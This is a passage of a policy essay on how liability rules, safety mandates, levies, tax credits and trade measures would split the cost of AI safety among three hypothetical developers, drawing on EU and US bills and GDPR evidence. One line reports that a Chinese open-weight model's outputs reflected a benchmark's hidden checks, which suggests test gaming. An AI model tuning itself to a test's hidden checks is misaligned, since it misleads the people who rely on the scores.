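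American courts would have to change their rules considerably to do this. They award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and they have never based punitive damages on harm that did not happen. They are also reluctant to award many times the victims' losses, and here the award would be 200 times those losses. Weil thinks state courts could make these changes, but that legislation is more likely. Legislation would also be faster and would tell developers in advance what they might owe.

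A jury would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, which experts disagree about. Weil replies that regulators face the same problem when they decide how strict to be, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed. This is fair, but a jury's bad estimate could bankrupt a company, while a regulator can correct its estimate later.

The example also equates a $2 billion award with a $2 billion risk, which is correct only if the smaller accident is certain to happen and lead to a successful lawsuit. If the chance is one in ten, the developer expects to pay just $200 million. For injurers who sometimes escape liability, the usual correction is to divide the damages by the chance of having to pay them (Shavell 2008, *liability for accidents*). Here, that would raise the award to $20 billion.

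Few developers could pay that, so the judgment-proof problem returns. Suppose near misses are five times as common as catastrophes, and each leads to an award that takes everything C has. A careless C would then have a 12% chance each year of losing its $1 billion, and a careful C a 3% chance. On average, being careless would cost C $120 million a year, and being careful would cost it $138 million. Weil's proposal would therefore reduce what C saves by being careless from $93 million a year to $18 million. Weil also wants developers to carry insurance that increases with the dangerous capabilities of their models, and C would still need that requirement to remove the remaining incentive to be careless.

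The proposal fails if catastrophes come without smaller accidents first. Developers might also learn to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without reducing the risk of catastrophe. Weil accepts both points and would limit punitive damages to cases where the same precautions reduce both kinds of harm.

### Proving who caused the harm

Under strict liability, victims don't have to prove that a developer was careless, but they still have to prove that it caused their loss. Without that requirement, one developer could end up paying for damage done by another's model. Causation is often hard to prove with AI because a model's behaviour depends on both the developer that trained it and the business that uses it. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that American courts have few precedents for dividing the blame.

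If victims of a $50 billion catastrophe could prove their case only half the time, under strict liability A would expect to pay $625 million a year and a careless B $500 million, so A would again be at a disadvantage. Care is cheaper for B only if victims succeed more than two-thirds of the time.

Liability claims over some kinds of harm will almost never succeed. *The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) gives the examples of election interference and of a developer whose published research helps its rivals catch up, which pushes the leading companies to hurry. If one of those companies then causes an accident, no court would hold the first developer responsible, so liability can't make a developer pay for speeding up the race.

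### Useful products that developers might not release

Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that strict liability would hold back innovation. Weil answers that it discourages a release only when the risks are greater than the benefits. That is true if the developer receives all of the benefits, but developers usually don't.

Suppose a new model would earn its developer $600 million before damages, give customers another $500 million of value beyond the price they pay, and cause an average of $750 million of harm. Society would gain $350 million from the release, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would lose $150 million, so it would not release the model.

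Weil would solve this with grants, tax credits or prizes for useful AI, instead of letting developers leave their victims uncompensated. A subsidy of just over $150 million would be enough here, and it would not weaken developers' incentive to take care. But a government would have to know which releases to subsidize, which is as hard as knowing how strict a standard should be. Weil points out that safety rules hold back releases too, and a badly outdated rule can do so without preventing any harm.

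### When regulation works better

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares the two approaches on four factors. Liability works better when companies know more about their risks than the government does, and when regulation would cost more to administer than lawsuits. Regulation works better when companies couldn't pay for the harm they might cause, or when victims might not sue.

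AI developers know their own systems best, which favours liability. Liability also saves some administrative costs, because courts act only after harm has occurred, whereas regulators have to inspect everyone. But the expense of lawsuits reduces that advantage. Estimates in Shavell's dictionary entry suggest that the liability system spends at least a dollar on administration for every dollar that victims receive. The other two factors favour regulation for the largest dangers. C couldn't pay for a $50 billion catastrophe, and thousands of people with small losses may never sue. Shavell concludes that governments should directly regulate activities that pose serious hazards to health or the environment, and advanced AI seems to fit that description.

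A government can use both minimum standards and liability. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) shows that this is generally best, because each has a flaw when used alone. Regulators set standards at the wrong level because they lack information, and liability deters too little because some injurers escape it or can't pay. In the example, a minimum standard would make C run the programme, and liability would give A and B a reason to do more than the standard requires.

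### The law in Europe

The EU's new product liability directive, as corrected in May by the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026), applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. It covers software, including AI. Law360's *EU Product Liability Directive 2024/2853* (2025) lists several changes that help victims. Victims can sue a wider range of companies, which may have to disclose evidence. Courts can presume a defect in some cases, and companies are also liable for faults in later updates.

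Under the directive, victims must still show that a product was defective, but not that anyone was careless. A company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is responsible even if another developer built the model. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), the directive covers injuries to people but not money that an agent loses. JPMorgan, for instance, leaves its customers to bear the losses their AI agent causes.

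The directive also protects only individuals, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, so a business like Hugging Face could not use it to recover its losses from OpenAI's tests. An injured person might also have failed to recover losses, because the models being tested were not on the market.

A second law, the AI Liability Directive, was meant to close some of these gaps. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 to help people sue when someone's carelessness with AI harmed them. Under it, courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and could sometimes have presumed that the carelessness caused the harm. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

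Recent accidents with AI agents have revived the idea. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discuss the gaps, including who should be responsible for harm during testing. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that centrist parties are divided over whether to bring the rules back. One Green member compared AI with faulty electronics, saying that nobody calls a phone charger innovative if it explodes in someone's house.

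### Proposals in the United States

The Trump administration prefers liability to new safety rules. Eastland reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks argue that existing liability law would work better. On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, the administration's AI task force told companies to report such incidents immediately and "remedy any and all harm". The task force did not say what would happen if they refused. Legal experts doubt that existing cybersecurity and product liability laws are strong enough to support this approach.

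Several members of Congress want to strengthen liability rules for AI developers. According to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026), the CLAIM Act, which Representative Lori Trahan released in draft on 7 October, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. People who are not customers need this most, because they have no contract with the developer and can't protect themselves by choosing a safer product. Any rule that helps them win more often also increases the damages a careless developer can expect to pay.

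Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill on hacking by AI agents. It would make both developers and operators liable, in criminal as well as civil cases (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Criminal penalties are one way to deter a company that can't pay damages, since its managers can still go to prison.

The AI LEAD Act, an older Senate bill, is broader. Senators Dick Durbin and Hawley introduced it in September 2025, and two more senators joined them the following March. It would let people sue developers for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises or an unreasonably dangerous product, according to PolicyRisk, a site that summarizes bills. Developers would have some protection if a customer had substantially changed the system without permission. Foreign developers would have to name an American agent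 whom victims could serve with a lawsuit, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary.

The announcement of the SAFE AI Act by the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs describes civil penalties for violations but does not mention a right for victims to sue. Civil penalties are useful because they punish a developer for breaking a rule even if nobody has been hurt yet. But they don't compensate victims or charge a developer for harm it causes while obeying the rules.

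### Protection for developers that meet a standard

Some bills would instead shield developers from lawsuits if they meet certain conditions. Illinois's SB 3444, which OpenAI supported in April 2026, would protect them when a disaster kills or seriously injures at least 100 people, does $1 billion of property damage, or involves the use of AI to make biological or similar weapons. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reports that a developer would have to publish safety and transparency reports, and would lose its protection if it had acted intentionally or recklessly.

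How such a shield affects A and B depends on what they must do to earn it. The table assumes that any developer without the shield is strictly liable, and that a safety report costs $5 million a year.

| What earns protection | A expects to pay | B expects to pay | A's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $750 million | $1,000 million | $250 million better |
| Running the full programme | $500 million | $1,000 million | $500 million better |
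| Publishing a yearly report | $505 million | $5 million | $500 million worse |

A liability shield for developers that run the full programme works much like a negligence rule, except that lawmakers define due care in advance, so companies know what they must do to be protected. A also gets a larger advantage over a careless B. But A no longer has a reason to adopt the new $50 million safeguard, and the public bears the remaining risk.

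If a report is enough to qualify for the shield, the shield brings back A's whole disadvantage and leaves the public to bear an average of $1 billion of harm a year from B alone. The Illinois bill is somewhat stricter because it makes an exception for recklessness. A court might well decide that running no safety programme at all is reckless. But B could probably avoid that finding with a cheap programme, because recklessness means much more than a lack of reasonable care.

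The AI LEAD Act would link safety rules to lawsuits in the opposite direction, by treating a violation of a safety law as a product defect. If a law required the full programme and B skipped it, victims would not have to prove that B's model was defective, but they would still have to prove that it caused their losses.

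## Checking who ends up paying

A law can charge developer A $500 million a year, but A may recover part of that by raising its prices. Businesses that build products on A's models may then charge their own customers more. Whatever A can't recover reduces its investors' profits or its staff's pay. Economists use the term "pass-through" for the share of a cost increase that ends up in prices. RBB Economics' *Cost pass-through* (2014), written for a British competition authority, borrows a rule from the study of taxes, that whoever a tax is levied on may not be the one who bears it.

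### What decides the split

Customers pay most of a cost increase when they have no good alternative. A law firm will probably accept a higher price if it has built its work around AI, but not if it can easily go back to older software. Customers also pay more of the increase when rival developers face it too. If only developer A screens requests and charges more for it, customers can move to developer B, but if both must screen, both can raise their prices.

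For a cost that grows with sales and affects every firm equally, RBB Economics gives the share passed on as

1 / (1 + θ(1 + E)).

Here θ runs from 0 under perfect competition to 1 for a monopoly, and E measures how the demand curve bends and is 0 for a straight line. For n equal firms that compete by choosing how much to sell, θ is 1/n. With straight-line demand, a monopoly passes on 50% of the increase, two firms 67% and three firms 75%.

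The table applies this model to A and B, each of which would pay $400 million a year to run the full safety programme. It leaves out C, which is too small to affect prices, and includes the profit each company gains or loses when customers switch or buy less.

| | Only A runs the programme | Both run it |
|---|---|---|
| Customers of A and B | Pay $267 million more | Pay $533 million more |
| A's profit | Falls by $533 million | Falls by $267 million |
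| B's profit | Rises by $267 million | Falls by $267 million |

When A acts alone, it loses more than the programme costs to run, because some of its customers move to B. A law that binds both companies halves A's loss without changing A's costs, and customers pay much of the difference. The exact figures depend on the model, and with other demand curves firms may pass on far less than half of a cost increase, or more than all of it. RBB Economics found some evidence that firms pass on more when a cost affects the whole industry, but no clear evidence of how much more.

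Investors, however, bear the programme's $100 million fixed cost in this model, because it doesn't change the most profitable price. That matters most for C, which would pay $108 million, nearly all of it fixed. If A and B raised their prices by about 1.3%, as the model implies, C could do the same and collect about $5 million more. Its investors would have to cover the rest of the cost or close the company.

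A shortage of computing power also changes how developers and customers split the cost. If developers sell all the computing power they have, prices depend on what customers will pay, and a cash cost such as a levy comes out of profits. But screening uses computing power that developers could otherwise sell, so it worsens the shortage and raises prices.

Businesses that build on the models pass on only part of any price increase to their customers. If a developer passes on 67 cents of each extra dollar of cost and an app maker passes on 80% of that, the app's users pay about 54 cents. The app maker absorbs 13 cents and the developer 33.

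### Evidence from data protection

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018, limits how companies use the personal data of people in the EU. Companies that break it risk fines of up to 4% of their worldwide revenue. MIT Sloan reports that the regulation raised the cost of data by 24% for software companies, though the study behind that figure did not measure the benefits to consumers.

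Frey and Presidente (2024), in *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, looked for the GDPR's effect in company accounts. They used data on 276,638 firms outside the EU from 2011 to 2020 to compare those in industries that sell more to European consumers with those in industries that sell less. Profits at the more exposed technology companies fell by 2.1%, while sales did not change. This suggests that investors bore at least part of the cost. Staff as a group apparently did not, since wage bills rose. Profits fell most at smaller companies, and the decline faded after about a year. Frey and Presidente warn that something other than the GDPR may explain part of the pattern.

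The GDPR also affected which suppliers businesses chose. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2020) studied the outside companies that websites use for services such as advertising and counting visitors. They visited more than 27,000 leading websites with a browser that appeared to be in France, just before the GDPR took effect and repeatedly afterwards until the end of 2018. Within a week of the GDPR taking effect, the average number of suppliers per site fell by about 15%, from 14.5 to 12.4.

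Small suppliers lost the most. The researchers measured concentration by adding up the squares of suppliers' percentage market shares, so two equal firms score 5,000 and a monopoly scores 10,000. The score rose by 17%, mainly because Google and Facebook gained share. According to the published version, *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), the overall effect had disappeared by the end of the year but persisted in advertising, the category regulators examined most closely. The study compares the same sites before and after and counts how many used each supplier, so it can't show whether prices rose.

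Business customers might favour large AI developers for the same reason, since a hospital may think A is less likely than C to get it into legal trouble. But the AI market in the example is already so concentrated that losing C would only raise the score from about 4,900 to 5,000. The greater loss would be the competition C might have provided later.

The evidence on new products is more disputed. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the GDPR drove out about a third of the apps and cut the number of new ones by 47%. The number of successful new apps, measured as those that reached 10,000 installations, fell by nearly as much. In their survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the new rules and costs, and one in eleven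 had decided not to launch one.

Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that the study had no control group and had overlooked Google's first large purge of outdated apps, in 2018. The total number of apps in Apple's store hardly changed around the time the GDPR took effect. These are serious objections to the figure for apps that disappeared. The fall in new apps is harder to dismiss because Janßen and colleagues also found it in Apple's store, though both stores may have been slowing down for other reasons.

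These results probably overstate what current AI laws would do to small developers. The GDPR applied to any business that handled Europeans' personal data, including one-person app makers, but the main duties in the American AI laws apply to a few large companies. The app study is more relevant to proposals without a revenue threshold. Nobody could predict which apps would succeed, so a cost that deterred weak apps also deterred good ones. The same may be true of AI companies.

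### Evidence from audit rules

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the Enron scandal, made American public companies assess their own financial controls and have an outside auditor check the assessment. Congress later exempted many small and young companies from the auditor's check. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a study by Congress's auditing office, examined the effect of losing the exemption, using a sample of 98 companies. Audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year a company lost the exemption. They had already risen by $80,000 the year before, as companies prepared, and rose by another $47,000 the year after. GAO doesn't claim that the sample represents all companies.

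The burden was much heavier for small companies. Fox News' *Sarbanes-Oxley Takes Toll on Smaller Firms* reports earlier GAO figures, from before most of the exemptions. Companies worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, compared with 13 cents for companies worth more than $1 billion. These fees include the ordinary audit, which would have taken a larger share of small companies' revenue anyway. Still, the ratio of nearly nine to one is close to that in the example, where C's burden is about eleven times A's. Researchers at RAND found that the higher costs had led more small companies to leave the stock market.

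The exemption may have reduced investors' protection. In 100 cases GAO examined where companies had to correct their published accounts, 73% of the exempt companies admitted to serious weaknesses in their controls, compared with 59% of the others. Official figures for 2014 to 2016 are less clear. Each year, 4.0% of the young, exempt companies made major corrections, but the rate for other exempt companies was 2.5%, slightly below the 2.7% for medium-sized companies that had to have the check. Young companies may also have weaker controls whether or not an auditor checks them.

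The pattern of fixed costs should also apply to AI, although $219,000 is tiny beside C's $100 million. The case for exempting small companies applies less well, because the people harmed by C's model usually haven't chosen to take that risk. Investors can see that a company is exempt and pay less for its shares, and several studies in GAO's review suggest that they do.

### Raising rivals' costs

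A company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule hurts its rivals more. Salop and Scheffman (1983) set out the theory in *Raising Rivals' Costs*. A large firm that tries to drive out rivals with very low prices loses money at first and may never earn it back. Raising its rivals' costs is profitable immediately, even if none of them closes, because they sell less and the large firm can charge more. One of their examples is a compulsory product standard, which may exclude rivals and yet be "virtually costless to the predator".

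In their model, such a strategy is profitable if it raises the market price by more than it raises the large firm's average cost, with that firm's output unchanged. If a rule adds $2 to the large firm's cost per unit and enough to its rivals' costs to raise the price by $6, the large firm gains $4 on every unit. The price rises most when buyers have few alternatives. Salop and Scheffman also show that raising every firm's costs equally can increase the whole industry's profits if newcomers can't easily enter.

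The model applies directly to A, which already runs the programme. A law that forces B to run it too costs A nothing and, in the earlier table, raises A's profit by $267 million. A would gain this whether it supported the law out of concern for safety or to hurt B. The law could still be worth having, because B's programme would prevent more harm than it costs.

C's problem is different because most of its cost would be fixed. *Raising rivals' fixed costs*, by Hviid and Olczak, points out that earlier theory dealt mainly with costs that vary with sales. A fixed cost helps A mainly if it makes C close or keeps a similar developer from starting. If C closed and A won half of its customers, A would gain $200 million in revenue and keep perhaps $100 million after paying for computing. That gain alone would not justify starting a $500 million programme, but a developer that already has one could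 get the benefit free.

Economists disagree about how often companies do this. In a paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Coate and Kleit accept that the theory is valid but call its practical uses "extremely limited". They examined two well-known cases and found that the theory did not fit the facts of either.

### What the leading developers have asked for

Critics say the leading AI companies favour rules that they can afford and challengers can't. The companies' defenders reply that the laws exempt small firms, and the state laws largely do. But an exemption based on revenue doesn't protect a large open-weight developer from a rule that no open-weight model can meet.

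The companies' known policy requests give the critics' theory mixed support. OpenAI's support for licensing in 2023 fits the theory, since licences tend to favour established companies. Its support for the Illinois liability shield doesn't, because cheap legal protection would also help careless challengers. Anthropic's leaked draft bill doesn't fit well either. Hashim reports that it would let evaluators certify themselves, and the lawyer Charlie Bullock expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Such audits would hardly burden C. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic mainly fears that the government will enforce rules against Anthropic itself.

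If so, lawmakers should worry at least as much about companies weakening a rule as about companies making it too expensive for newcomers. The evidence is limited, though, because companies do much of their lobbying in private.

### Four ways to help small developers

An exemption saves C $108 million a year and saves A and B nothing. If C's models are as dangerous as A's, the public loses protection worth an average of $750 million a year. The exemption is worthwhile only if C's models are less than about a seventh as dangerous as A's, and a developer's revenue is a poor indicator of how dangerous its models are.

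Scaling duties to a developer's size sacrifices less safety. Suppose the law capped C's safety costs at 5% of its revenue, or $20 million. Using free tools, C could run a set of tests for about $1.8 million, adapt a guard model for $3 million and screen requests for $8 million, leaving about $7 million for staff. C would save $88 million compared with the full programme. If the smaller programme prevented half as much harm, the public would lose protection worth $375 million a year.

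A tax credit pays developers to do more safety work. *Racing to Safety* (Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, 2026) proposes a credit for safety research, along with incentives for customers to buy secure products. It favours credits partly because ordinary regulation seems to burden American companies but not their foreign rivals. If no law required the safety programme and a credit covered 20% of its whole cost, A would get back $100 million and its disadvantage against B would fall to $400 million. If a law did require the programme, A and B would get $100 million each and C about $22 million, so 90% of the public money would go to the two companies that need it least. If C owed no tax because it made no profit, it would get nothing unless the government paid the credit in cash.

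A credit doesn't weaken any safety requirement, but like other cash subsidies it rewards spending rather than results. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel also propose taking back tax benefits from unsafe developers to pay for public safety. If B lost $100 million in tax benefits, A's disadvantage would fall further, to $300 million.

A levy on revenue could pay for shared tools. In the example, a levy of 0.15% would raise the $60 million a year that the free guard model and tests cost. A and B would pay about $30 million each and C $0.6 million. If the law required the full programme, A and B would each save $30 million and C $59 million, even after paying the levy, because the three would no longer build separate versions of the same tools. No safety is lost if the shared tools are as good as the ones they replace. Because the levy grows with sales, developers could pass part of it on to customers.

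A larger levy could pay all of C's fixed costs. At 0.25% of revenue, A and B would contribute about $50 million each, and C's burden would fall from 27% to 2.2%, slightly below A's. C would still run the full programme, so the public would keep the protection that an exemption gives up. A and B would object to subsidizing a competitor, and C would have less reason to keep its costs down. The levy would also become expensive with many small developers. With ten companies like C, A would have to contribute about $455 million a year, almost as much as it spends on its own programme.

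### The three developers under every instrument

The table gives yearly costs in millions of dollars, before anyone passes them on. B and C do no more safety work than a rule requires, except that C runs the programme when it has to buy insurance. The liability rows include average damages or premiums, and B could lower its costs in the first three by running the programme. A charity pays for the free tools unless a levy funds them, and taxpayers pay for the credits. The table leaves out speed limits because their main burden is delay.

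| Instrument | A pays | B pays | C pays | A compared with B | C's burden | Who runs the full programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 0 | 0 | 500 worse | 0% | A |
| Yearly safety report | 505 | 5 | 5 | 500 worse | 1.3% | A |
| Voluntary accord between A and B | 500 | 50 | 0 | 450 worse | 0% | A |
| Full programme required, but not enforced | 500 | 0 | 0 | 500 worse | 0% | A |
| Full programme required and enforced | 500 | 500 | 108 | Equal | 27% | All three |
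| The same, with C exempt | 500 | 500 | 0 | Equal | 0% | A and B |
| The same, with C's costs capped | 500 | 500 | 20 | Equal | 5% | A and B, and C in part |
| Free guard and tests, no law | 440 | 0 | 0 | 440 worse | 0% | A |
| Full programme required, free guard and tests | 440 | 440 | 48 | Equal | 12% | All three |
| The same, with a levy paying for the tools | 470 | 470 | 49 | Equal | 12% | All three |
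| 20% tax credit, no law | 400 | 0 | 0 | 400 worse | 0% | A |
| Full programme required, 20% tax credit | 400 | 400 | 86 | Equal | 22% | All three |
| Full programme required, levy paying C's fixed costs | 550 | 550 | 9 | Equal | 2.2% | All three |
| Negligence | 500 | 1,000 | 20 | 500 better | 5% | A |
| Strict liability | 750 | 1,000 | 20 | 250 better | 5% | A |
| Strict liability with $50 billion of insurance | 750 | 1,000 | 358 | 250 better | 90% | A and C |
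| Full programme required, plus strict liability | 750 | 750 | 113 | Equal | 28% | All three |

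## Dealing with developers the rules do not reach

In every row of the last table, the law applies to all three developers. If B is based abroad and the law requires the full programme only of domestic developers, A pays $500 million a year, B pays nothing, and A is back at its original disadvantage.

Economists call it leakage when a rule moves part of an activity, and part of its harm, to places the rule doesn't reach. Customers may switch to a foreign developer, or a developer may move abroad. AI adds another route, because a foreign developer can publish its model's weights and people anywhere can then run the model without dealing with the developer.

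### How close the outside rivals are

Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Kimi scored 337 on an index that puts models from different years on one scale, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

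Other measures give a longer gap. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months. An earlier analysis of 17 tests, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Open-weight developers may tune their models more closely to public tests, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's outputs have reflected one test's hidden checks. Three months is therefore probably a low estimate. Closed developers may also have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, as Raschka notes.

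The gap in hacking ability may be smaller than people assumed. A November report on Chinese models by the Republican chairs of two House committees cites an American developer's finding about the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, a Chinese company (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The developer found that the model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back from general release five months before. But the developer competes with Zhipu, and although the US standards institute called Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model at hacking so far, that doesn't show it equals Mythos.

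American companies already use Chinese models widely. Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen on US servers to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models and estimates that replacing one of them, embedded in a larger system, could take six months.

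Moonshot charges half as much for Kimi K3.1 Pro as Anthropic does for Claude Opus 5.5, as Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The cost of safety explains very little of this gap. In the example, the full programme costs A 2.5% of its revenue. If A dropped the programme and passed the whole saving on to customers, a rival charging half as much would still be far cheaper. A minimum standard should therefore raise prices too little to drive many customers abroad.

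Delay could have a larger effect. A law that held back A's models by two months would use up most of a three-month lead if foreign developers kept their pace. But they might slow down too, because a developer that depends on copying slows down when the leader does. The House committees say that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect the answers of American models and copy their abilities. Nobody knows how much of the Chinese developers' progress comes from copying, or therefore how much a delay at home would shrink the lead.

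### Covering everyone who sells in the market

The EU's AI Act applies to any developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the developer is based. The table shows what this and other responses would do in the example. It assumes that A and B each earn half of their $20 billion in the country with the law, and that B earns $500 million from government customers there. Each response is added to the law for developers based in that country.

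| Response | A pays | B pays | A's disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $500 million | $0 | $500 million |
| The law also covers B's sales in the country | $500 million | $300 million | $200 million |
| The government buys only from developers that run the programme for it | $500 million | $110 million | $390 million |
| The government refuses all products from B's country | $500 million | $0 | $500 million |
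| B's country requires a programme half as expensive | $500 million | $250 million | $250 million |
| B's country requires the full programme | $500 million | $500 million | $0 |

If the law covers B's sales in the country, B must pay the $100 million fixed cost and 2% of the $10 billion it earns there. A still spends $200 million more than B because it also screens its customers elsewhere. The law could equalize costs by letting A stop that screening, but someone abroad could then use either model to attack a target in the country.

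B would not leave the market to avoid the rule, because it keeps about $5 billion of its sales there after paying for computing, far more than the $300 million. If the law had no revenue threshold, a foreign developer that earned less than about $208 million in the country would do better to leave.

Threatening to exclude a developer from a market does not work if the developer earns nothing there. Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had paid Chinese model developers nothing, so those developers would lose no revenue from either company if they were shut out of the American market. This may change, because some newer Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and developers that charge for these would have revenue to lose.

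### What carbon border charges suggest

Climate policy has the same problem. A steelmaker that pays for its carbon emissions can lose sales to one abroad that doesn't. Since January 2026, the EU has applied a charge to imports such as steel and cement, based on the carbon emitted in making them and the carbon price that European producers pay. Importers only start buying the certificates that cover this charge in 2027, so it is too early to measure the effect.

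The best evidence comes from simulations. In 2014, the economists Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion pooled the results of 25 studies. Emissions abroad rose on average by 14% of the amount saved at home without a border charge, and by 6% with one. The charge therefore prevented more than half of the leakage in these simulations. Some leakage remains partly because the charge covers only imports, so European steelmakers still compete at a disadvantage in other countries, as A does in the table. Also, when some countries burn less fuel, it becomes cheaper for the rest. A limit on computing power at home might similarly leave more chips for developers abroad.

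The comparison is too favourable to AI rules in two ways. First, customs officers can stop a shipment of steel, but a model's weights arrive as a download. Second, a little leakage does much less damage in climate policy. If 6% of the saved emissions reappear abroad, the policy still achieves 94% of the intended reduction. But if one badly secured AI system can cause the whole disaster, as in Polborn's earlier model, a single careless developer outside the rules can undo most of the benefit.

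### Government purchasing

Governments can also decline to buy AI from these developers. A bill introduced in June 2025 would have blocked Chinese AI from federal agencies, AP reported. The House committees' report goes further, with 12 recommendations that include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*.

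A ban based on a developer's nationality costs B sales but gives it no reason to be safer, since B would stay banned even if it ran the full programme. Making government sales conditional on safety works better. To keep its $500 million of government sales, B would have to spend $110 million to build the programme and screen those customers' requests. Those sales bring in about $250 million after computing costs, which is more than the $110 million, so B would comply. But B could still sell an unscreened version to everyone else.

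Governments have good security reasons to ban models by nationality from sensitive systems, such as the fear of hidden instructions in a model, but they shouldn't expect such a ban to level the cost of safety. A ban on all Chinese models could even raise that cost, because it would cover Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, one of the better free guard models.

Enforcing either kind of rule requires knowing which model a product contains. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. The committee therefore recommends an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product.

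### Duties on hosts and deployers

If a law can't reach the developer, it may reach the companies that distribute or run the model. Large open-weight models need a lot of hardware. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, takes up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 when compressed, which is too much for a single consumer machine (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*). Most people who use it will rent access from a company that runs it for many customers. Moonshot distributes the weights through Hugging Face (Moonshot AI, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*), a company within reach of American and European law.

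A law could make the companies that run such models screen requests. If a business spends $10 million a year on computing for a downloaded model, monitoring at the 20% overhead used earlier would add $2 million. This would move the running cost from the developer to the user and remove part of the price advantage of an unscreened model. The fixed cost of testing is harder to move. It would be wasteful for a hundred businesses to each test the same model for dangerous abilities, so a government institute would have to test it once for all of them.

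Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that builds a model into a product sold in the EU already takes on the developer's duties if the developer clearly excluded the EU from the model's release. American states have mostly not shifted duties this way. The laws in California and New York bind only developers, whereas SB 1047, the California bill vetoed in 2024, would also have covered companies that supply computing power, as CSIS notes.

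These duties bind law-abiding businesses, but criminals can avoid them by running a smaller model themselves or renting computers in a country without the rule. In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. A screening duty on hosts would have helped only if the attacker had rented the model from a company that complied.

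### Matching standards abroad

The gap closes completely only if B's own country requires the same work. China's economic planning agency said on 3 November 2026 that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. If those standards covered hacking and biological weapons and China enforced them, A would lose much of its reason to complain about Chinese rivals.

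Governments would have to compare what each country's standards prevent, as well as what they cost developers. China, for example, already makes chatbot companies control political content, which costs them money but does nothing to stop a model from helping someone build a weapon. Where two countries' standards match, each government could accept the other's inspections, as aviation regulators do with aircraft, so that developers pay for only one set.

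Governments also face a version of the developers' problem. If one country imposes the full programme, another can attract developers by asking for less. An international agreement removes the incentive to do this if each side can check that the other is keeping to it. There is little groundwork for such an agreement so far. The commitments companies made in Seoul in 2024 are voluntary, and CSIS observes that international meetings have since turned from safety towards sovereignty, investment and adoption.

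The United States and China could still start with a narrow agreement, such as one on testing models for help with biological weapons, which threaten both countries. An agreement on pace would be more valuable to A, which has the most to lose from delay, but compliance would be harder to check.

### The dispute over open weights

Developers who publish weights object that many safety rules would make it impossible for them to continue. In the summer of 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft and more than 250 other organizations signed a letter arguing that open-weight AI widens access, strengthens competition, gives users more control and contributes to security. They asked for targeted measures instead of sweeping restrictions. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, adds that safety proposals too often assume a single company that controls how people get and use its product, which is control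 that open developers don't have.

Both sides have commercial interests. Nvidia sells the chips that people use to run open models. Anthropic, which has released no open-weight models and competes with those who do, did not sign the letter, while OpenAI and Google signed a few days late. Masnick (2026) accuses Anthropic of claiming to oppose a ban while asking for rules that would remove whatever makes open models useful.

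The draft SAFE AI Act has intensified the debate. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would let the government block dangerous models and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Critics say it would end open release because they think it would in effect require a license to publish weights and make developers liable for versions that other people have modified.

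The example supports them on liability. Suppose C runs the full programme and publishes its weights, and users then strip out the safeguards. The yearly chance of a $50 billion catastrophe returns to 2%, an average of $1 billion of harm a year. If C had to insure against all of it, the premium would be two and a half times its revenue, so C would stop publishing. If the free model were worth $3 billion a year to its users, society would then lose a net benefit of $2 billion a year. C would stop anyway because it would bear the whole $1 billion and receive none of the $3 billion, whereas a closed developer collects part of the value it creates.

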